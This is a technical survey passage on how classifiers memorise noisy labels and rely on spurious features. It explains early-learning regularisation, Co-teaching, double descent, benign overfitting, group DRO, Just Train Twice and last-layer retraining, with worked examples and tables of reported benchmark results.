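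*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 pretrained models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions, without further training on the task. The tests used ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a second object can mislead a model about the type of car. The last row of the table compares models that differ only in the size of their main network.

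| Measure | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model, in percentage points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The correlation of 0.48 on CelebA probably reflects other differences between large and small models, because the larger models' advantage disappeared in the matched comparisons. The average loss on UrbanCars is weak evidence that size does harm, since the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13. Any harm may also have a different cause than in Sagawa's experiments, because these models did not train on the task's labels and so had no exceptions to memorise.

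Training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the models in the two groups also differ in other ways. ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

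## How models come to fit wrong labels

An overparameterised model can memorise wrong labels as easily as minority examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. An image network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all 50,000 training labels but scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the whole training set but scored 85.8% on the test images.

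On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels without explicit regularisation, and about 90% with it. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random. The networks had learned what they could from the correct labels and memorised the rest.

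### Why correct labels usually come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained 100 networks for one epoch each. On real data, many images were easy for nearly all the networks or hard for nearly all of them. On random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. The easy images presumably fit simple patterns that many examples share, which a network learns before it memorises individual examples.

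In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) use the gradient to explain why a network learns to predict the true classes before it fits the wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to the wrong labels.

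Suppose 80 of 100 similar cat pictures are labeled "cat" and 20 are labeled "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of $q$. Each correctly labeled picture pushes the cat logit up with a gradient of size $1-q$, and each mislabeled one pushes it down with a gradient of size $q$.

| Probability of "cat" | Total push from 80 correct labels | Total push from 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
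| 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 19 |

The gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. A model that could not tell the pictures apart would stop there. An overparameterised model can continue, because each wrong label contributes a gradient four times as large as each correct one at that point, and the model can fit that label by using details found only in its picture.

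Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear classifier, when the data form two round clusters with many input dimensions and slightly more examples than dimensions. Gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the true boundary, so it predicts the true labels of more of the mislabelled examples. Eventually it memorises every wrong label.

### Early-learning regularisation

Their remedy uses the model's early predictions, made before it has memorised much. For each training example, it keeps a running average $\mathbf{t}$ of the model's predictions $\mathbf{p}$:

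$$\mathbf{t} \leftarrow \beta\,\mathbf{t} + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{p}$$

It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss that rewards agreement with this average:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log\!\left(1 - \mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_i\right)$$

The extra term contributes the following amount to the gradient for the logit of class $c$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{p_c\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{t} - t_c)}{1-\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{t}}$$

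Suppose both the prediction and the running average for a cat picture are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Then $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{t}=0.82$, and the fraction is $-0.4$ for "cat". With $\lambda=2$, the term reduces a wrong label's downward push on the cat logit from 0.9 to 0.1 and increases a correct label's upward push from 0.1 to 0.9. The term therefore weakens the effect of wrong labels and keeps correct ones influential after the model has fitted them.

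Liu and colleagues report these test accuracies, in percent. "Class-dependent" noise swaps labels between particular classes instead of choosing them at random. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text.

| Dataset | Noise | Cross-entropy | With early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, random | 81.9 | 89.2 |
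| CIFAR-10 | 80%, random | 53.8 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, class-dependent | 80.1 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, random | 48.2 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, class-dependent | 42.7 | 73.3 |
| Clothing1M | about 38.5%, real | 69.1 | 72.9 |

The gain was much smaller on real mistakes than on artificial ones at a similar rate. With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, the combination of a second network, averaged weights and training on blended images also raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6%.

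### Early stopping and small-loss selection

A simpler approach is to stop training before the model starts to memorise wrong labels. It is hard to know when to stop, because a noisy held-out set may not show when memorisation starts and a clean one may not exist. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, propose a test that needs no correct labels. They give random labels to a small batch of images, take one training step on a copy of the model, and measure how far the loss on that batch falls. A large fall means the model memorises easily. In one comparison, a network trained on clean data took 99 steps to fit a single wrong label, while one trained on 50% noise took 2.

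This measure, averaged over training, had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of wrong training labels the networks had fitted. Forouzesh and colleagues used it, together with training accuracy, to choose among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. The networks they chose averaged 76.2% test accuracy, compared with 77.9% for networks chosen using the true labels.

Small-loss selection continues training but drops the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that these are the mislabelled ones. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, do this with two networks:

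1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in a batch.
2. Each selects the share $R$ of examples on which its own loss is smallest.
3. Each takes a training step on the examples that the other selected.

In epoch $T$, the networks use a share $R = 1-\tau\min(T/10,\,1)$ of each batch, where $\tau$ is the noise rate. With 45% noise, they use nearly all of each batch at first and 55% from epoch 10 on. The exchange matters because a network that selects its own training examples reinforces its mistakes. This table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The single-network method is a version of MentorNet, an earlier selection method.

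| Noise | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50%, random | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| 45%, each class confused with one other | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known, and accuracy can depend heavily on the drop rate. On handwritten digits with 45% noise of the last kind, dropping 45% of examples gave 87.6% accuracy, dropping 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping 68% gave 69.5%. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) points out that the method also requires a classifier that is already reliable enough for a small loss to indicate a correct label.

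### A task where wrong labels come first

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They corrupted some of the labels and used the full training set at every step. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones with each of AdamW, Adam, Muon and stochastic gradient descent. The difference in speed was modest, but larger when fewer labels were wrong.

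To explain this, they compare how much one step lowers the loss per example in each subset. With $g_c$ and $g_w$ as the summed gradients of the correct and wrong examples, and $n_c$ and $n_w$ as their numbers, the rates are

$$\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_w)}{n_c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g_w\cdot(g_c+g_w)}{n_w}$$

At the start of training, the two gradients partly conflicted, but both rates were positive and the second was larger. Liu and Lu argue that small batches weaken the effect, because a step that helps memorise one batch's wrong labels seldom helps memorise the next batch's.

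Batch size cannot be the whole reason, since the theorem of Liu and colleagues also covers training on the full dataset at every step and gives the opposite order. The tasks also differ. When the data form two clusters, the average example of each class already points towards the right boundary, so the correct labels reinforce each other from the first step. In the addition task, knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help predict the answer, so the correct labels share no such simple pattern.

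Liu and Lu also report that a network fit wrong labels before correct ones on MNIST, but chance explains their figures. With 5% of labels wrong, the network's first-epoch predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that predicts the true digit 2.86% of the time predicts one of the other nine 97.14% of the time. If each of those nine is equally likely to be the wrong label, the prediction matches it by chance in $97.14/9 = 10.8\%$ of cases. By the second epoch, the network's predictions matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

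It therefore seems safe to assume that models fit correct labels before wrong ones on ordinary images, but this is doubtful for tasks whose rule has no easy first approximation. On the addition task, selecting small-loss examples in the first epochs would tend to keep the wrong labels. Early stopping would fail too, because the networks fitted all their training data quickly and test accuracy improved only much later.

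These networks learned the rule even though they also memorised wrong labels. The weights of each hidden unit form a rough wave across the 113 numbers, and Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each. Test accuracy then became nearly perfect, even for networks trained with 80% wrong labels. This repair requires knowing in advance that the solution is periodic.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak in test error at the size where the model can only just fit its training set. A model of that size has very few ways to fit the labels, so fitting the wrong ones distorts its predictions. A larger model has many ways to fit the same labels, and training can find a smoother one.

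Linear regression shows this exactly. Take $n$ examples with $d$ independent inputs of equal variance and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. When many solutions fit, choose the one with the smallest weights. With normally distributed inputs, the noise adds the following expected error on new inputs:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1} \;\text{ for } d<n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1} \;\text{ for } d>n+1$$

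With 100 examples, the added error is about $\sigma^2$ at 50 inputs, $98\sigma^2$ at 98 inputs, $\sigma^2$ again at 200, and $0.01\sigma^2$ at 10,000.

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) finds that label noise raises the double descent peak in test error and moves it to larger models, though some networks show no peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent should not appear with early stopping, and it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

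### When fitting noise is harmless

The formula above covers only the harm from noise. With 10,000 equally strong inputs and 100 examples, the smallest-weight solution also misses about 99% of the signal. Benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts nearly as well as possible, requires inputs of unequal strength.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives the condition. The inputs must vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in far more directions than there are examples. The total variance in the weak directions must also be small compared with the number of examples. The model then stores each label's error in the weak directions, where a new input hardly overlaps with it. With $k$ strong directions and effectively $R$ weak ones, the noise adds an error of roughly

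$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

For 10 strong directions, 1,000 examples and a million equal weak directions, this is about $0.011\sigma^2$, up to a constant factor.

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that the result generally fails when the true relation between inputs and labels is not linear, even if the inputs meet the condition. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) notes that much less is known about classification. The gains from early-learning regularisation suggest that memorised noise harms image networks.

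A change in the inputs can make stored noise harmful again. If the weak directions in the last example have ten times as much variance in use as in training, the second term grows tenfold. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that overfitting stays benign under covariate shift if the overall variance in the weak directions does not grow much. This variance must be spread over many directions in training, but not in use, where only its size matters. Shifts in the strong directions can raise the number of examples needed from order $k$ to order $k^3$. These results assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, so they don't cover a spurious feature whose correlation with the label reverses.

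### Rare examples look like mistakes

Methods that drop or discount high-loss examples can also drop or discount correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) made some classes harder to learn by giving them fewer examples, and separately added wrong labels. Both changes raised the loss and lowered the model's confidence.

Suppose a dataset has 9,900 majority examples and 100 minority examples, and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. The minority label appears on 95 true minority examples and 495 mislabelled majority examples, so 84% of the examples with that label are mislabelled. If the model has so far learned to predict only the majority class, all 590 examples with the minority label have a high loss, and the correctly labelled ones cannot be distinguished by their loss.

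Dropping the 500 examples with the highest loss would remove about 80 of the 95 genuine minority examples. Weighting the classes equally would give each example with the minority label about 16 times the weight of any other, and 84% of that extra weight would go to mislabeled examples. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) argues for concentrating on the highest losses to protect rare examples. That advice is sound when the labels are clean, but otherwise it also concentrates training on wrong labels. Methods that give extra weight to a first model's errors have the same weakness.

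Timing makes the conflict worse, because Co-teaching can discard rare examples before the model has learned from them. It reaches its full drop rate at epoch 10, but in the CIFAR-10 tests of Bachoc and colleagues, accuracy on a class cut to 1% of its images stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. Early-learning regularisation has a similar problem. If the model's early predictions give a rare example a 90% chance of belonging to the majority class, the extra term cancels most of the push from a correct label, as it did with the cat pictures.

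### Why fitting a single example can be necessary

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a good learner sometimes has to memorise examples it cannot distinguish from mistakes. In Feldman's model, the data consist of many small subpopulations, such as a bird species seen from an unusual angle, and knowing the labels of some may reveal little about the labels of others. A subpopulation that appears once in a training set of $n$ examples could be an outlier that will never matter again, or it could make up about $1/n$ of future data. In the second case, fitting its one example improves predictions for the whole subpopulation.

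The cost of not fitting such an example is the expected frequency $\alpha$ of its subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

For 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A model that guesses among ten classes on these examples gets 90% of them wrong. This raises its error by $0.17\times0.47\times0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, above the best learner's 15%. If no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, the increase nearly disappears.

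Label noise reduces the benefit of fitting a label but doesn't necessarily remove it. The benefit is multiplied by the gap between the probability that the given label is right and the probability of the next most likely label. If nothing else is known about the example, 20% random noise over ten classes gives a gap of $0.80-0.02=0.78$, so fitting the label is still worthwhile. When 45% of labels in each class move to one other class, the gap is only 0.10. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one brings no benefit and can do harm.

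Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets. They measured memorisation as the difference in accuracy on an image between networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. For about 32% of the images, the difference was at least 0.3. Removing these images from the training data lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images included both unusual and mislabelled ones, so removing only the unusual ones would probably have lowered accuracy more. For 1,298 of the 50,000 test images, accuracy depended strongly on one training image.

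How quickly a network forgets an example can help to distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) trained a network on one half of the data, then continued training it only on the other half. The network learned both rare and mislabelled examples slowly. It quickly forgot the mislabelled ones, but the speed of forgetting was almost no help in finding rare ones. An example that the network learns slowly and retains is therefore more likely to be rare than mislabelled. The test may still fail for an example that is the only one of its kind, because the second half contains nothing similar to reinforce it.

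Checking labels by hand avoids having to guess which ones are wrong, and the checker can use the model to choose which labels to check. In the example with 10,000 labels, someone who checked only the 590 examples with the minority label would find 495 of the 500 mistakes and keep all 95 genuine minority examples.

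## Methods that protect minority groups, and how well they work

Methods for protecting minority groups differ mainly in how many group labels they need. Some need a label for every training example, such as the type of background in each bird photo. Others need labels only on a small held-out set, and a few need none. With fewer labels, a method has to infer which examples belong to the minority.

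### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs group labels for all the training data. It minimises the loss of whichever group does worst, instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$, with all weights adding up to one, and solve

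$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The solution is the same, because the maximum over $q$ puts all the weight on the worst group. During training, however, the weights shift gradually:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
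4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The first example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2, so its group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.2} = 0.305$. The weights now add up to 1.055, and dividing by this sum gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each other group. If the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups, then after ten draws from each group, waterbirds on land have 69% of the weight.

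Weighting groups by size differs from group DRO because the smallest group is not always the hardest. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two approaches after tuning the L2 penalty and the length of training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with equal sampling from each group and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, it was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO. They also proved that, for convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. However, finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, and such weights may not exist for neural networks.

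Group DRO can lose its advantage when a model fits every training example, because every group's training loss is then almost zero and the worst group's loss can barely be reduced further. This table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
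| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One epoch only | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual size on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It forces the model to make some training errors, and the objective then determines which groups have those errors. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds without strong regularisation shows that group weights can matter even in a model that fits all its data, possibly because their effect had not yet faded. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where group DRO needed early stopping.

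Even a regularised model overfits small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

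The group labels need not be exact. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%. It was 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ERM.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling every example can be expensive. For CivilComments, someone would have to mark every demographic group that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, instead use the errors of a first model to find likely minority examples. They train a model by ERM for a short time and collect the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model from the start on the loss

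$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i$$

The first model must stop early, because a model that fits all its training data leaves $E$ empty.

The method depends on the first model relying on the spurious feature. Suppose its prediction matches that feature in all but a share $\epsilon$ of cases, and the feature agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the data. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show that minority examples then make up this share of the errors:

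$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the errors. On Waterbirds, the error set $E$ would contain about 235 minority and 91 majority images. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ to 20 would then raise the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to about 43%. If $\epsilon$ is 0.10 instead, minority examples make up only 32% of the errors.

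Mislabelled images also end up in the error set. If 5% of all labels are wrong and the first model always predicts from the background, mislabelled majority images make up half of the set.

Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. However, Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential.

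### What retraining the last layer reveals

If group labels are available for a validation set, an engineer can also train on that set. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network by ERM on the ordinary training data. They then retrain only the last layer, as Kang and colleagues did for rare classes, but on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Because balancing discards some of the held-out data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

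This works because networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background got 73.8% of the worst group right on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. When every training image had the matching background, accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94.0% on grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on grey images, so the spurious backgrounds had done little damage to the bird features.

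They also found that a Waterbirds logit is roughly the sum of one contribution from the bird and one from the background. Suppose a waterbird contributes $+2$ to the waterbird score and a forest background contributes $-3$. The total is $-1$, so the network predicts a landbird. Halving the weight on the background features raises the total to $+0.5$, which corrects the prediction without changing the features.

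These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple spurious half and a harder core half. When the spurious half agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. At 100% agreement, a new last layer still recovered the core feature well when the core half was a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Simplicity bias can therefore affect the features themselves if the spurious half always agrees with the label in training.

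This table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, as Kirichenko and colleagues report it.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | validation, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation, for tuning and training | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
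| Subsampling to equal groups | training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | not reported |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Except on MultiNLI, last-layer retraining does about as well as group DRO with far fewer group labels. Retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

Retraining only the last layer cannot change a network in every way that full training can. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape, and a standard one classified by shape in only 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with the original texture removed raised this share to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

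### The objection from medical images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but no malignant ones did. To get the missing group for validation and testing, they pasted patches into malignant images. These are the accuracies in percent:

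| Group | ERM | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that did worst under ERM. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch did worst, at 77.7%. The lowest accuracy in any group therefore rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but the retrained model also produced many more false alarms.

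They also examined the units that feed into the last layer. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and retraining could keep the first kind and remove the second. Other units responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Retraining kept some of these units. The last layer can only change the weight of a unit as a whole, so it cannot keep the unit's response to the lesion and remove its response to the patch.

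The evidence is limited because the balanced set had only 60 images per group, the malignant images with patches were artificial, and the maps that show what a unit responds to can be inaccurate. On Waterbirds, Le and colleagues obtained almost the same gain as Kirichenko and colleagues, from 72.9% to 92.6%. The method therefore depends on whether the network has learned the core and spurious features separately.

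### How much weight the minority needs

Subsampling the held-out set to equal groups wastes data, and weighting the loss avoids this. Class weights lose their effect when a model can separate its training data, but a retrained last layer often can't. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for this case with two classes and a squared loss. Their features form one round, bell-shaped cloud per class. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the minority and majority class, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The minority weight that gives both classes the same error is

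$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. The second corrects for limited data and disappears when examples greatly outnumber features. With a 20% minority and five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% on each class with a weight of 7 and 9.1% with subsampling.

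The formula holds only if $\delta < 2\pi_+$, that is, when the minority has more than half as many examples as there are features. With fewer examples, no weight makes the two errors equal, and the minority always does worse.

Real features rarely meet the theory's assumptions, and most carry little information about the task. Stromberg and colleagues therefore counted only the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, which left three directions in a CelebA task with a 21% minority. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, neither weight was the best. Their analysis covers classes, so it does not show how to weight groups defined by a spurious feature.

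### How the methods compare under equal tuning

Published results are hard to compare because each new method tends to come with its own careful tuning. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets using the same tuning procedure. They tried 16 random settings for each method, then ran the best one three times. Their main comparison uses no group labels, even for choosing the settings, so methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead.

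These are some of the worst-group accuracies, in percent. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| Kang's classifier retraining | 76.3 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 66.1 |
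| Kirichenko's last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Just Train Twice has almost no advantage over ERM here, and simple class balancing is about as good as group DRO. The two methods that retrain the last layer do best on average. Kirichenko's method probably has an unfair advantage on Waterbirds because it retrains on the validation data, where the backgrounds are already balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

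How much these methods help depends on what is wrong with the data. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where a spurious correlation dominated and by 11.9 points where class imbalance dominated. When an attribute was merely rare, balancing the classifier made no difference, but balancing the data used to learn the features gained 1.1 points. No method outperformed empirical risk minimization (ERM) when the test data contained attributes that never appeared in training.

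Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For example, if 100 of 1,000 X-rays show disease, a model that finds 50 of those cases and raises 18 false alarms has a precision of 74%. A model that finds 80 cases but raises 180 false alarms is much more accurate on the diseased class, but its precision is 31%. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision of any class tended to move in opposite directions.

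Later comparisons show that results depend heavily on the experimental setup. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, quote results from the same benchmark with group labels available. Group DRO then reaches 89.0% on CelebA, compared with 68.3% in the table above, but only 78.6% on Waterbirds, far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Sixteen random settings may be too few to find the unusually strong regularisation that group DRO needs. Even ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% between papers that use the same pretrained architecture, so small differences between results from different papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

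Park and colleagues also propose a method that uses group labels. It finds a spurious direction by comparing the average features of groups with the same class but different backgrounds, and a core direction by comparing those of groups with the same background but different classes. An added loss term discourages the classifier from using the spurious direction and encourages it to use the core direction. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is 12.6 points above the group DRO result they quote, but no higher than the original group DRO result from 2019.

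### Group labels in model selection

Authors often say a method works without group labels when they mean only that it does not train on them. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to choose settings. The choice of settings matters because worst-group accuracy varies widely between settings and between epochs of a single run, often when average accuracy hardly changes.

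Yang and colleagues measured how much this choice can lower worst-group accuracy. They stopped training at the epoch that was best by a given rule, then compared its worst-group accuracy with the highest reached at any epoch. The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over many methods.

| Rule for choosing the epoch | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
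| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting a model by overall accuracy can lower accuracy on minority groups by more than most methods raise it. Selecting by worst-class accuracy requires no group labels and does nearly as well on average as the ideal choice, so it is a sensible default.

Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy can still fail when a spurious feature affects both classes equally. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of validation images of each class. A model that uses only the background gets 95% on both classes, while one that recognises 90% of the birds in every group gets 90%. Selection would then choose the first model, even though it misclassifies every image in the two groups where the background doesn't match the bird. A few group labels in the validation set would reveal this.

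### Finding groups automatically

Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses no group labels for training or tuning. Like Just Train Twice, it treats a model's errors as a sign of minority membership, but it builds the inferred groups into the classifier. After a first round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch of errors. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch, and further rounds can split the branches again. The method uses the lowest validation accuracy among its inferred groups to decide when to stop.

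On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people captured 73% of the blond men. A branch can capture most of a minority group and still consist mostly of other examples. At the Waterbirds training proportions, 82% of the landbirds on water is about 151 images, while about 269 landbirds on land miss their easy branch.

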